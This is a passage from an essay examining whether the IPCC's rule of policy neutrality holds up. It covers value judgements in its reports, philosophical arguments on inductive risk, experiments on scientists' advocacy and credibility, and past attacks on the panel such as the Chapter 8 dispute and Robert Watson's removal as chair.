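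The authors also argued about the colours. An early version started with green, but many people took green to mean no risk at all, so the authors dropped it. Another draft had some blue at the bottom of the economic column because several studies had found net gains from slight warming. Others, including William Nordhaus, had found losses even from slight warming, and the team removed the blue. One economist recalled that they finished with "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on" because everybody was too exhausted to keep fighting. Others thought the final colours were extremely conservative. These are memories of arguments from about a decade earlier, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of them, but the interviewees agree that the evidence alone did not determine the colours.

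Governments also disagreed about the colours. In the review of the 2001 report, an American reviewer called the evidence on impacts "very speculative" and complained that the chapter implied policy recommendations. A German reviewer worried instead that colours that darkened only at two or three degrees would give readers a false sense of security, because coral was already bleaching and glaciers were already shrinking. These complaints suggest that no arrangement of the colours would have looked neutral to everyone, though they do not show that the one chosen was the right compromise.

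During the review of the 2007 report, an American reviewer warned that the panel would "get into discussions of theology". The remark was about one sentence, which stated that ethical, moral or religious arguments may inform value judgements, though later accounts sometimes apply the warning to the whole chapter. France wanted to delete the same sentence. Other American complaints were about the whole chapter, including one that it "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgements". China and Finland praised the chapter for stating that scientific arguments alone cannot define dangerous interference.

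A smaller change to the same chapter reveals more. One graph in the draft showed the chances of passing 2°C, labelled as the European Union's threshold. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was a political judgement. The authors agreed, kept the line where it was, and renamed it a "representative threshold of 1.4°C", which is the same temperature measured from 1990 instead of from pre-industrial times. The EU's target still determined where the line went, but readers could no longer see this from the label.

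Governments then left an updated version of the burning embers diagram out of the 2007 summary. Stephen Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, blamed the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, though he conceded that some scientists also found the colours too subjective. Opponents also had a procedural argument, because the new diagram was not in the underlying chapter.

When the diagram came up for approval again in 2014, the draft had dotted lines relating to the 1.5°C and 2°C targets. The UK, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing them "so as to appear scientifically neutral". The lines marked temperatures that governments had discussed or agreed, while the colours reflected the authors' judgement of how serious the risks were. Removing the lines would therefore have made the diagram look more neutral without removing any value judgements.

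### How much evidence is enough

The scientists who drew the burning embers diagram knew they were making value judgements. In a well-known 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make them even when they state plain facts. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

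A little algebra makes the point clearer. Suppose that a panel has to decide whether to warn a coastal state that the sea will rise by more than a metre. Let *p* be the probability that it will, *m* the harm from failing to warn when the danger is real, and *a* the harm from a false alarm. The panel should warn if the expected harm of silence is greater than the expected harm of warning:

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently *p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

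If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should warn as soon as the probability, *p*, passes 10 percent, but it should wait for 90 percent if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed danger. Two panels could therefore agree on all the evidence, including *p*, and still disagree about whether to warn. The same formula applies to other warnings, including one about AI systems above some threshold of training computation.

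In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument from the final conclusion to the steps before it. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists classified the same borderline slides of rat liver differently. A pathologist who counts borderline growths as tumours will make dioxin look more dangerous than a colleague who does not. By the time a panel reviews the study, that decision is already part of the data. Douglas thinks values can help determine how much evidence is enough, but they cannot take the place of evidence.

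According to the philosopher Ahmad Elabbar, most philosophers who work on the question agree that a panel has to appeal to values to justify its standards of evidence, but they disagree about whether those standards should be uniformly high or vary with the case. Uniformly high standards are predictable and hard to manipulate for political reasons, but Elabbar objects that they can be unjust. Some regions have much less climate research than others, so a panel that applies the same high standard everywhere will have less to tell people in the less-studied regions. This is a good objection, and a slightly uncomfortable one for the IPCC, because demanding the same evidence for every region seems neutral.

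### Hedging as a way out

Gregor Betz offered the best-known defence of value-free advice in 2013. He accepts that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject an uncertain hypothesis, but he argues that advisers can hedge instead. A scientist who is unsure whether the sea will rise by a metre can report a probability, a range, or only that such a rise is possible. Conditional findings are also hedges of this kind. If the hedge is wide enough, the resulting statement is beyond reasonable doubt, and nobody has to weigh the consequences of error before making it.

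The carbon budget table is good evidence for Betz, because it lists five probabilities and leaves readers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Sea level also supports his case. In 2007 the panel left some extreme but very uncertain projections out of its estimates, and Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that coastal planners would want to know about them. The 2021 summary included such a possibility with a hedge. Under very high emissions, a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence. Readers can decide whether this matters to them, as it would to an engineer designing a nuclear power station on the coast but not to a farmer planning next year's crops.

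Rudner anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 67 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 67 percent, which could also be wrong. He was right, but I think his point has limited practical force, because scientists can hedge the probability too, for example by giving a range.

The more serious difficulty is that a hedged finding can be certainly true but useless. No government could plan with the finding that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide will warm the planet by between zero and ten degrees, though it is beyond doubt. Authors have to decide how much certainty to give up to provide a useful answer. The IPCC's range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C, for instance, is only "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66 percent. A narrower or wider range would have suited other readers. Authors also have to decide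 which possibilities deserve a mention, since an enormous number cannot be ruled out.

Assessors can leave some of these value choices to the reader. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate change assessments*, examine how a decision-maker could use the IPCC's statements of confidence and likelihood together. In their approach, the decision-maker considers the stakes and then decides how much confidence to require of a finding before relying on it. Policymakers then do the weighing of errors that Rudner assigned to the scientist, in line with the democratic argument for neutrality.

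But this works only for possibilities that the report includes. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank 2017) discusses how economists should represent an uncertain chance of climate catastrophe in their models. Martin Weitzman argued that avoiding catastrophe should shape the whole analysis. An economist who leaves catastrophe out because nobody knows its probability has in effect set that probability to zero, and a minister cannot restore it later. So Betz seems to be right about most individual sentences, but his argument is weaker for whole reports, because writing one also involves choosing which sentences to include.

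### A map of several goals

Ottmar Edenhofer's comparison of scientists to mapmakers is part of a larger proposal that he and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch published in 2015. They accept that facts and values are hard to separate, and they do not think a report can avoid the problem by taking a goal from politicians and calculating the means. People often find out whether they want a goal only when they see what it involves. A government may favour a 2°C limit until it learns how much farmland the necessary bioenergy would occupy, and then prefer steeper cuts now or a different limit.

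Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want assessments to explore several goals and several routes to each one, with their side effects and benefits, and to include the views of people who disagree about values. Policymakers could then revise their goals as they learned more. This is a considerable improvement on a report with a single goal. For example, it would make the choice of discount rate visible, because an assessment could show one route at 5 percent and another at 1 percent.

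The map would have too many routes. Four temperature goals, the five probabilities from the carbon budget table, three discount rates, three ways of sharing the effort among countries, and a choice between pathways with and without bioenergy with carbon capture give 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 routes, and that leaves out other choices, such as whether to use nuclear power. Governments in Berlin could not agree in three days on how to sort countries by income, so they would not approve 360 routes line by line. The authors would have to pick perhaps five, which would bring back the problem of selection. Still, it would be better to present five routes with openly different values than five that all rest on the same hidden ones.

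In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*, Brown and Havstad (2017) doubt that scientists can leave the value choices to others even in principle. Scientists make many such choices in the course of their work, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones, so they cannot collect them at the end and hand them to a minister. In Douglas's rat liver example, no minister is going to classify the slides, and nobody can print a separate version of the report for every way of classifying them. Scientists therefore cannot defer every value choice, but this does not show that they should make the large ones themselves, such as the probability in a carbon budget, which fit easily into a table.

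### Whether "neutral" misleads

In another paper, Havstad and Brown call the IPCC's claim to be policy-neutral "extremely misleading" and argue that misunderstandings of it have harmed the panel's work and image. They do not want the IPCC to start recommending policies. They think "neutral" has a defensible meaning that fits what the panel actually does, and that future advisory bodies should choose their words more carefully.

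Brown and Havstad explain part of the danger in a companion paper, *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*. They argue that an advisory process that looks free of values is a tempting target, because anyone who influences it can present their own values with the authority of science. They compare this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to regulate it. The Berlin session fits the description fairly well, since governments removed an unflattering assessment of their own treaties and the summary was still officially neutral.

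I think Havstad and Brown are right about what the word "neutral" means. An ordinary reader told that a report is neutral will probably assume that its authors' values made no difference to it, and the carbon budgets, the pathways and the burning embers all show that they did. The claim about harm is harder to assess because it is about cause and effect. An analysis of the word cannot show that the IPCC would have had fewer enemies if it had described itself differently.

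Malik (2026) goes further, arguing that the formula "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" reinforces an ideal of value-free science, that this ideal can push concerns about justice aside, and that detachment is itself a failure of responsibility. The first part of this is plausible, and Elabbar's argument about regions with little research supports it. But it does not follow that the panel should take sides on policy. A pathologist who has to use judgement on a borderline slide should tell the doctor that it was borderline, but she is not entitled to choose the patient's treatment. The IPCC was similarly open in 2021, when it printed five probabilities for each carbon budget, but not in 2007, when it kept the EU's threshold and removed the label identifying it as the EU's.

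## How neutrality is supposed to prevent attacks, and what experiments found

Defenders of the neutrality rule rarely spell out how it is supposed to protect an assessment, but their reasoning seems to be roughly as follows. A neutral report endorses no policy, so people who oppose a policy have no reason to reject the report. Readers of all political views come to see its authors as impartial. Anyone who attacks the report then looks unreasonable and loses credibility, so fewer people attack it.

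Neutrality is supposed to prevent attacks through a causal chain that links opponents' motive, the authors' reputation and what opponents risk by attacking. If the chain holds, governments, the public and organised opponents, such as industry lobbies and think tanks, should behave in particular ways.

| Link | Governments | The public | Organised opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motive | Accept findings even if the obvious policy would hurt them | Believe a finding whether or not they like the policy it suggests | Fight the policy and leave the report alone |
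| Reputation | Rely on the report whichever side of a negotiation they are on | Trust the authors about equally across parties | Struggle to portray the authors as activists |
| Cost | Lose standing with other governments if they attack the report | Think less of a politician who attacks it | Lose the ear of journalists and officials if they attack it |

Even if neutrality doesn't remove an opponent's motive to attack, it could still deter the attack by making it expensive enough. But a panel's reputation can also give opponents more reason to attack, because it makes the panel's assessments more influential. Suppose that a carbon tax would cost an oil company $10 billion, and that a new assessment makes the tax one percentage point more likely. The assessment then costs the company $100 million on average, so a campaign that cancels half of the assessment's influence is worth $50 million.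 The company will run the campaign if it costs less than that, including any damage to the company's own reputation.

A reputation for impartiality makes the campaign more costly, because the public will think worse of a company that attacks a fair-minded panel. But people also take such a panel more seriously, so discrediting it is worth more to the company. If the assessment now makes the tax two percentage points more likely, the campaign is worth $100 million. Neutrality therefore deters this company only if it raises the cost of attacking by more than it raises the value of a successful attack. Advocates of a carbon tax would still want the panel to be credible, but credibility does not necessarily mean fewer opponents.

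### Reading a policy into a finding

On a rival account, neutrality changes little because people can work out the policy implications. Anyone who reads that burning coal warms the planet can guess that someone will propose burning less. A reader who dislikes that proposal has a motive to doubt the finding, whether or not it comes with a recommendation.

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this tendency solution aversion. Their 2014 paper, *Solution Aversion*, reported four studies, three of them experiments with between 120 and 188 participants. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, a statement that came from the IPCC, according to VICE News. Some then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of regulation as a response to the warming, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free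 market, for example through new green technology.

Everyone saw the same evidence about warming, but Republicans' belief in it varied with the policy paired with it. With the regulatory policy, 22 percent of Republicans thought temperatures would rise by at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 percent with the free-market policy. The policy made no difference to Democrats, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), a summary from the researchers' own institution.

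Liberals did something similar when the subject was crime. Participants read about violent home break-ins and a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. When the proposal was for looser laws, those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. So the effect does not seem to be limited to conservatives or to climate change.

The samples were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If about 30 Republicans saw each climate policy, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 33-point gap would run from roughly 10 to 56 points. The direction of the effect is believable, particularly since it appeared on more than one subject, but the 33-point figure is unreliable.

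These results count against the motive link, because people doubted a finding when they disliked the policy attached to it. It is less clear whether they count against neutrality, because the 22 and 55 percent both come from people who had seen a policy, and a neutral report recommends none. Leaving out recommendations protects the finding if Republicans who see no policy respond like those who saw the free-market one. It does nothing if they expect a carbon tax anyway and respond like those who saw one.

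Campbell and Kay's explanation points towards the second possibility. They attribute Republicans' scepticism partly to a conflict between their values and "the most popularly discussed environmental solutions". People already know these solutions from the news, so leaving them out of a report cannot make readers forget them. A panel might do better to describe a wide range of policies, including some that conservatives like. This would be compatible with neutrality, provided the panel did not choose the policies to please one side. It would also be closer to Edenhofer and Kowarsch's map of several routes than to leaving policies out altogether.

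Leaving out recommendations should work best when people have not yet learned which policy goes with a finding. They may not have learned this for some findings about AI. A report that AI systems can help people build weapons could support licences for developers, a pause, or more spending on defences, and a reader might like one of these and hate another. But people would soon learn to link the report with a particular policy once politicians and companies began to argue about it.

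### Following the party

Many people never infer a policy from a finding themselves, because politicians they trust have already told them what to think. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* distinguishes "top-down" from "bottom-up" explanations of why Americans disagree about the climate. In the top-down explanation, conservatives doubt climate science because their leaders do. Solution aversion is mostly a bottom-up explanation. Campbell told VICE News that it was "about ideology not about party membership".

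The American evidence fits the top-down explanation fairly well. *Their Economy and Our Health*, a paper on how to communicate climate change to a divided public, describes conservative Republicans as siding with party elites when they dismiss climate science. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity*, a review of research on the American divide, cites survey data in which Republicans had the highest trust in science of any group in the early 1970s and the lowest by the 2000s. A general preference for small government cannot explain the change by itself, since Republicans had it in both periods.

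Organised groups probably contributed. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* reports that, from the 1990s, conservative think tanks cast doubt on climate science and warned that cutting emissions would damage the economy. It also cites research linking over 90 percent of books that reject climate change to such think tanks. The scientific and economic arguments fit together if the think tanks' real target was climate policy. Even without a recommendation from the IPCC, they could see that its findings would strengthen the case for regulation.

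Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. In 41 of the countries, they found no credible evidence that people on the left and right differed in their trust in scientists. In some countries in Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more. If right-wing ideology itself made people distrust scientists, the pattern should be much more uniform across countries. Cologna and her colleagues suggest that the attitudes of political leaders may explain the pattern better. The survey asked about scientists in general, so it cannot establish what causes people to doubt climate science.

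Experiments on vaccines come closer to showing cause and effect. *Endorsements vs. information* reports one from October 2020, before any Covid vaccine was available, in which some Americans were told that Donald Trump had endorsed vaccination. This reduced people's intention to get vaccinated by 9 percentage points on average and divided them by party. Among Trump's own voters, his support could help. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) studied 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85 percent more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to get it.

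*Endorsements vs. information* also found that an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. When people saw his endorsement alongside Trump's, it cancelled both the average drop and the partisan division. This gives some support to defenders of impartial experts, but Fauci was recommending a course of action. Republicans and Democrats responded to him in the same way because they regarded him as a medical expert rather than a politician, not because he avoided making recommendations. Recommending vaccination is admittedly less political than recommending a carbon tax.

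If party leaders decide what their supporters think of an assessment, its wording matters mainly through its effect on those leaders. The public will rarely read enough of the assessment to learn whether it recommends anything.

### Dr Wilson's Facebook posts

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known test of whether advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. They varied the degree of advocacy in the post. The team published the results in 2017. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, an article in The Conversation by one of Kotcher's co-authors, describes them.

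In the most factual of the six versions, Wilson noted that carbon dioxide had recently passed 400 parts per million. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, or urged action without specifying any. In one he argued for limiting emissions from coal power plants, and in another for building more nuclear power plants. Only the nuclear version made people consider him less credible, and only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Most versions did not noticeably reduce trust in the scientific community.

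Of the six posts, the one about the risks and benefits of several policies is closest to what the IPCC does. It made Wilson no more credible than openly recommending limits on coal plants did, which counts strongly against the reputation link. Conservatives also rated him lower than other people did whether or not he advocated anything, as the rival account predicts.

The nuclear result suggests that people care more about which policy a scientist supports than about whether the scientist advocates at all. Thürmer and his co-authors describe another experiment consistent with this in the 2026 paper discussed below. Climate scientists gained credibility when they suggested education campaigns in newspaper articles, but not when they recommended regulation and mandates. An assessment that recommended a popular policy might therefore keep its credibility, but the policies that would cut emissions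 fastest are often unpopular with some people.

The Wilson experiment was a mild test. With about 200 people per version, Kotcher's team could easily have missed a small effect. Readers saw one post but not the interview it advertised, and they rated all of Wilson's statements as more scientific than political. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as permission to speak without considering the repercussions.

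### Scientists at protests

Stronger forms of advocacy do more damage. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which Americans read about one activist scientist and one non-activist scientist.

In the first, with 491 participants, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave talks and interviews and claimed to be "a neutral expert". People rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the neutral expert's at 5.65. The difference is small, though unlikely to be due to chance, and people agreed with the two scientists' comments about equally. This is one of the few experiments in which a scientist explicitly claims to be neutral, and the claim seems to have helped little. The small difference is more surprising because the activist also said there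 was no strong divide between research and activism.

In the second experiment, with 636 participants, police had recently arrested the activist for trying to block trains, while the other scientist taught classes and organised lectures. This time, confidence in the scientist's findings fell from 8.15 to 6.71 on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust in other scientists in the same field fell too, from 5.52 to 5.13 out of 7. The losses were greater among people on the right and people who already had little trust in science.

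The damage to the field matters for assessments because one author's behaviour could harm a panel even if its reports recommend nothing. This supports the IPCC's rules on public statements as much as its rule on the text. But recommending a carbon tax in an IPCC report is very different from getting arrested on a railway line. Thürmer and his colleagues distinguish activism from advocacy, by which they mean supporting solutions through conventional channels.

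### When *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden

Institutions write assessments, and Eos notes that people might have reacted differently to Wilson's views if they had come from an institution or professional society. The closest evidence on an institution is about the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

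Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their belief that the journal was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, and their belief that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Most experiments with a single short message change opinions by far less. Biden supporters' trust barely rose. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37 percent of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 23 percent of those who knew about the endorsement.

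The endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* without noticeably changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

This is the best experimental support for the reputation link. An institution that takes sides can lose the trust of half the political spectrum, so it has a reputation to protect. The effect was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. A panel that has promised neutrality for decades might suffer similarly if it started recommending policies. NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science* describes a related experiment where a text worked best when it did what readers expected of the scientist, whether that was to inform or to persuade.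 Breaking a promise of neutrality may therefore be much worse for a panel than never having made one.

Two other findings are less favourable to neutrality. Trump supporters in the control group, who had read only about the journal's design, already considered *Nature* less impartial than Biden supporters did, by 0.66 standard deviations. Zhang also showed participants a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change and attributed it to *Nature*. The endorsement lowered trust in the journal but had almost no effect on whether people believed in human-caused climate change, presumably because most had made up their minds long before.

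Endorsing a candidate is also much more partisan than recommending a policy. Zhang acknowledges this and places his experiment near the high end of a scale of advocacy, above Kotcher's. A climate panel that recommended a carbon tax, or an AI panel that recommended a pause, would fall in between. How people reacted would probably depend on whether they already associated the policy with one party.

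### What people want from scientists

Surveys give little evidence that the public demands neutrality. In Cologna and colleagues' survey of 68 countries, only 23 percent of people disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and only 19 percent disagreed that scientists should communicate their findings to politicians. Conservative and right-leaning people were less supportive of scientists taking part in policymaking. In a US survey cited by Thürmer and colleagues, 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

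People who approve of advocacy in general, without being told what the scientists will advocate, may be imagining scientists who agree with them. In 15 focus groups in Denmark, which Thürmer and colleagues also cite, citizens, journalists and scientists largely preferred neutral communication to political prescription. A minority of 23 percent can also matter a great deal. Any government can block an IPCC summary, so a single government that objects to advocacy counts for more than a large majority of the public that doesn't.

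Neutrality probably hasn't given climate scientists a reputation for impartiality either, at least in the United States. *There is not one public* reports that only 32 percent of American adults in a 2016 Pew survey thought the best available evidence influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Only 23 percent thought the same of concern for the public interest. By then the IPCC had followed its neutrality rule for at least 18 years. Many of those people had probably never heard of the rule, though, and their opinion of climate scientists might have been even lower without it.

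Credibility affects whether people accept a finding. *Learning from and about scientists* reports an experiment with 2,545 people, some of whom were told that climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Up to about 40 percent of the message's effect on belief seemed to come from a better opinion of the scientists. The most important part of that opinion was how skilled people thought the scientists were. A panel can demonstrate skill by getting its facts right, whether or not it makes recommendations.

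In *They never appear on TV*, researchers asked people in South Africa and Germany what makes a prominent scientist trustworthy. One respondent distrusted such scientists because "they usually push government agendas". Another thought that "a panel of scientists would be much more trustworthy" than an individual. These are single remarks, not measured opinions, but both are relevant to the IPCC, which is a panel of scientists whose work governments approve. Someone like the first respondent would not be reassured to learn that the panel recommends nothing, because governments went through its summary line by line.

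### Experiments without attackers

In most of these experiments, members of the public, usually Americans, saw a short message from a single scientist, and researchers measured the effect minutes later. The IPCC, by contrast, has addressed governments for decades through reports that most people never read. A small loss of trust after one Facebook post could fade by the next day, or it could grow if opponents repeated the same accusation for twenty years.

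The people who attack assessments also differ from Campbell and Kay's participants, who had only a few minutes to infer a policy from a finding. Delegates and lobbyists have more time, and a delegate's job is to work out what a sentence will mean in the next negotiation. That is why the delegates in Berlin fought so hard over the income figures, which contained no recommendations. On this evidence, the motive link looks even weaker for governments than for the public.

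Organised opponents also change what the public hears. McCright, Charters and colleagues (2015) pointed out that earlier research on how to present climate change had ignored organised denial in American media, and so may have overestimated how much a well-chosen message achieves. The same is probably true of experiments on neutrality. A reader who finds a report impartial in a survey may think otherwise after a week of hearing that its authors are activists. Scientists' silence may even help these opponents. A post from Massey University in New Zealand criticises scientists, including the IPCC, for leaving advocacy to interest groups, who may not have the evidence on their side.

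Defenders of neutrality hope that a politician will lose more trust by attacking a neutral report than by attacking one that makes a recommendation. This is the hardest part of their argument to test, because the experiment has to include an attack. It could give people a panel's report with or without a recommendation, show them a politician accusing the panel of bias, and measure how much trust the panel and the politician each lost. None of the experiments described here did this. Even a result that supported the defenders would apply only to politicians who need the trust of the people in the sample, whereas a politician whose supporters already dislike the panel could gain by attacking it.

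## Attacks on the IPCC since 1995 and what each was aimed at

The experiments did not include attackers, but the IPCC has had many. Since 1995 its opponents have accused it of rigging a chapter, pushed out a chair and voted to stop its funding, and in 2026 the United States left it. Neutrality clearly does not make the panel immune to attack, but it might make attacks rarer or less effective. The charges opponents chose are some evidence about that, because a ban on recommendations can only prevent attacks on recommendations.

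Critics of the IPCC can attack a finding, such as the claim that people are warming the planet, a procedure, such as how authors revised a chapter, a person, or a policy that they expect to follow from the report even though the panel never proposed it. Only attacks on recommendations that the panel or its leaders actually made are complaints about policy prescription.

Asayama, De Pryck and Hulme, in *Controversies*, sort the IPCC's disputes by origin rather than by target: factual errors, irregular procedures, disagreements among experts, and quarrels over which questions the panel should ask. Sorting by origin is more useful for improving the reports, but it can hide what an attacker wanted. The Himalayan glacier affair, for example, began with a wrong date but led to calls for the chair to resign.

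### The price of a life

The first big dispute of the period came from environmental groups and delegates from developing countries, not industry. When governments met in Geneva in July 1995 to approve Working Group III's summary, these critics were furious about a chapter on the costs of climate change. The chapter put a money value on deaths, and that value was 15 times as high for rich countries as for poor ones.

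The figure came from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying. Suppose people in a rich country would each pay $150 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Ten thousand such payments prevent one death on average, so economists value a "statistical life" there at $1.5 million. If people in a poor country can afford only $10 each, the same calculation gives $100,000.

According to Asayama and colleagues, the chapter's authors refused to change their numbers and dismissed some of the criticism as an attempt to "hijack an essentially scientific process". They were right that poorer people pay less to avoid risks. But using those amounts to add up the world's damage gives a death in a poor country a fifteenth of the weight of one in a rich country. That is a value judgement whether or not anyone uses it to recommend a policy, so the critics were attacking both a finding and the values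 within it. When governments approved the summary a few months later, they left the chapter intact, but the summary now stated that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives.

### Chapter 8

The best-known attack followed the IPCC's first finding that people were probably changing the climate. Working Group I met in Madrid in November 1995 and agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests that there is a discernible human influence". Chapter 8 of its report contained the evidence, and the chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, revised it after the meeting.

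The Global Climate Coalition, one of the industry lobbies that had begun attacking the panel before the Rio summit, compared the printed chapter with the version that governments had accepted in Madrid and listed the differences in *The IPCC* (1996). The printed chapter dropped the concluding summary, which had said that no study had "positively attributed" any of the observed change to people. It also dropped the answer "We do not know" to the question of when scientists would identify a human effect. A statement doubting that "unambiguous" attribution would come soon now doubted only that "completely unambiguous" attribution would.

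On 12 June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz (1996), a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, made the charge in the *Wall Street Journal* article *A Major Deception on Global Warming*. He wrote that in more than 60 years in American science he had never seen a "more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz had not attended the meetings or asked Santer about the changes.

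Santer had certainly made changes. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) examines whether he broke any rules. Schneider had signed a letter defending Santer, so he was not a detached judge, but the article concedes a good deal to Santer's critics. The panel's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it. Santer argued that the rules required authors to respond to comments, including those made in Madrid. The American government, in its review, had called it "essential" that the authors modify their text after the Madrid discussions. None of the 96 countries represented in Madrid ever supported the charge against him.

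Edwards and Schneider say the full panel accepted the revised chapter in Rome that December, while the Global Climate Coalition says it accepted the old one. *Nature* considered the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but its editorial conceded that the revisions might have produced "a subtle shift" towards the report's conclusions.

Most of the coalition's complaints were about procedure, but one was about policy prescription. The revised chapter distinguished "practically meaningful" attribution from "statistically unambiguous" attribution. The coalition read this as a hint that policymakers need not wait for rigorous proof, and objected that the chapter's authors had "neither the license nor the competence" to express a view on that.

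The coalition had a point, because Rudner's argument implies that how much proof to demand before acting is not a question for climatologists alone. But the authors had said only that two standards exist, not which to use. Demanding unambiguous proof before cutting emissions is also a value judgement, and it suited the coalition's members.

Seitz was fairly open about his economic worries. If IPCC reports led to carbon taxes and limits on growth, he wrote, the effect on the world's economies would be "major and almost certainly destructive". The panel had not proposed a carbon tax. Seitz also suggested abandoning the IPCC process, or at least the part dealing with the evidence on climate change, if the panel could not follow its own procedures. In a letter to the same newspaper, the physicist Fred Singer accused the panel of providing "a scientific cover for political action".

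Santer lost a summer of research because of the attack. He and 40 other scientists replied in the *Journal* on 25 June, though the editor altered their letter before printing it, as the marked-up copy in the *BAMS Open Letter* shows. The IPCC later made its review rules more formal and appointed review editors to oversee them. But the attack did not discredit the finding with governments. On 17 July the United States announced that it would support binding emissions targets, and its representative, Tim Wirth, quoted the report at length.

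### Robert Watson

The atmospheric chemist Robert Watson, who succeeded Bert Bolin as IPCC chair, was also chief scientist of the World Bank and had worked in Bill Clinton's White House. On 6 February 2001, seventeen days after George W. Bush became president, Randy Randol of ExxonMobil's Washington office faxed a memo to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. In *Global Climate Science* (Randol 2001), he asked, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

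Most of the memo is about people. Randol wrote that Watson was "hand picked by Al Gore" and that the American delegates to the latest IPCC session were Clinton holdovers with "aggressive agendas". He wanted the scientists John Christy and Richard Lindzen, both critics of mainstream climate projections and lead authors in Working Group I, to take over scientific leadership of the American side. He also wanted the panel's next meeting postponed until the new administration had reviewed the American position.

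Randol had two complaints about Watson's public statements. In November 2000, at the climate talks in The Hague, Watson previewed the panel's next report before governments had approved it. He warned his audience that the conclusions could still change, but Randol thought Watson wanted press coverage for his "personal agenda" before anyone could challenge it. Watson had also told the Associated Press that the United States was "way off meeting its targets" and that China, in his opinion, had done more. Randol objected that China had no targets under the Kyoto Protocol.

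Neither statement recommended a policy. But a chair who grades governments' climate policies is not neutral about them, so the complaint was reasonable even if it came from an oil company. Energy lobbyists and some Republican politicians went further and accused Watson of building a scientific case for using less coal and oil, Revkin (2002) reported in *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel*.

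The Bush administration did not renominate Watson as IPCC chair. On 19 April 2002, in Geneva, governments elected the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri with 76 votes. Watson got 49 and a third candidate got seven, according to Fowler's *US scientist voted off international climate panel*.

The memo's influence on this is hard to judge. White House officials told Revkin that it had no bearing on their decision, and Exxon later said that it had passed the memo on but not written it, according to RenewEconomy's *End of the Pachauri era*. The United States had only one vote, and many developing countries wanted a chair of their own, as Dickson noted at the time. According to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002), delegates thought the American vote improved relations with India and let Washington claim to be helping developing countries. Most important, they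 thought, a panel without an American chair would have less influence in American politics.

If that is right, the administration objected less to Watson's advocacy than to the attention he got. Pachauri's first statements fit this explanation. He told Physics Today that "we really need to go far beyond" the emissions cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty Bush had already rejected. If the administration wanted a chair who would keep quiet about policy, Pachauri was a poor choice, although it may not have known what he was going to say.

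### Emails, glaciers and Rajendra Pachauri

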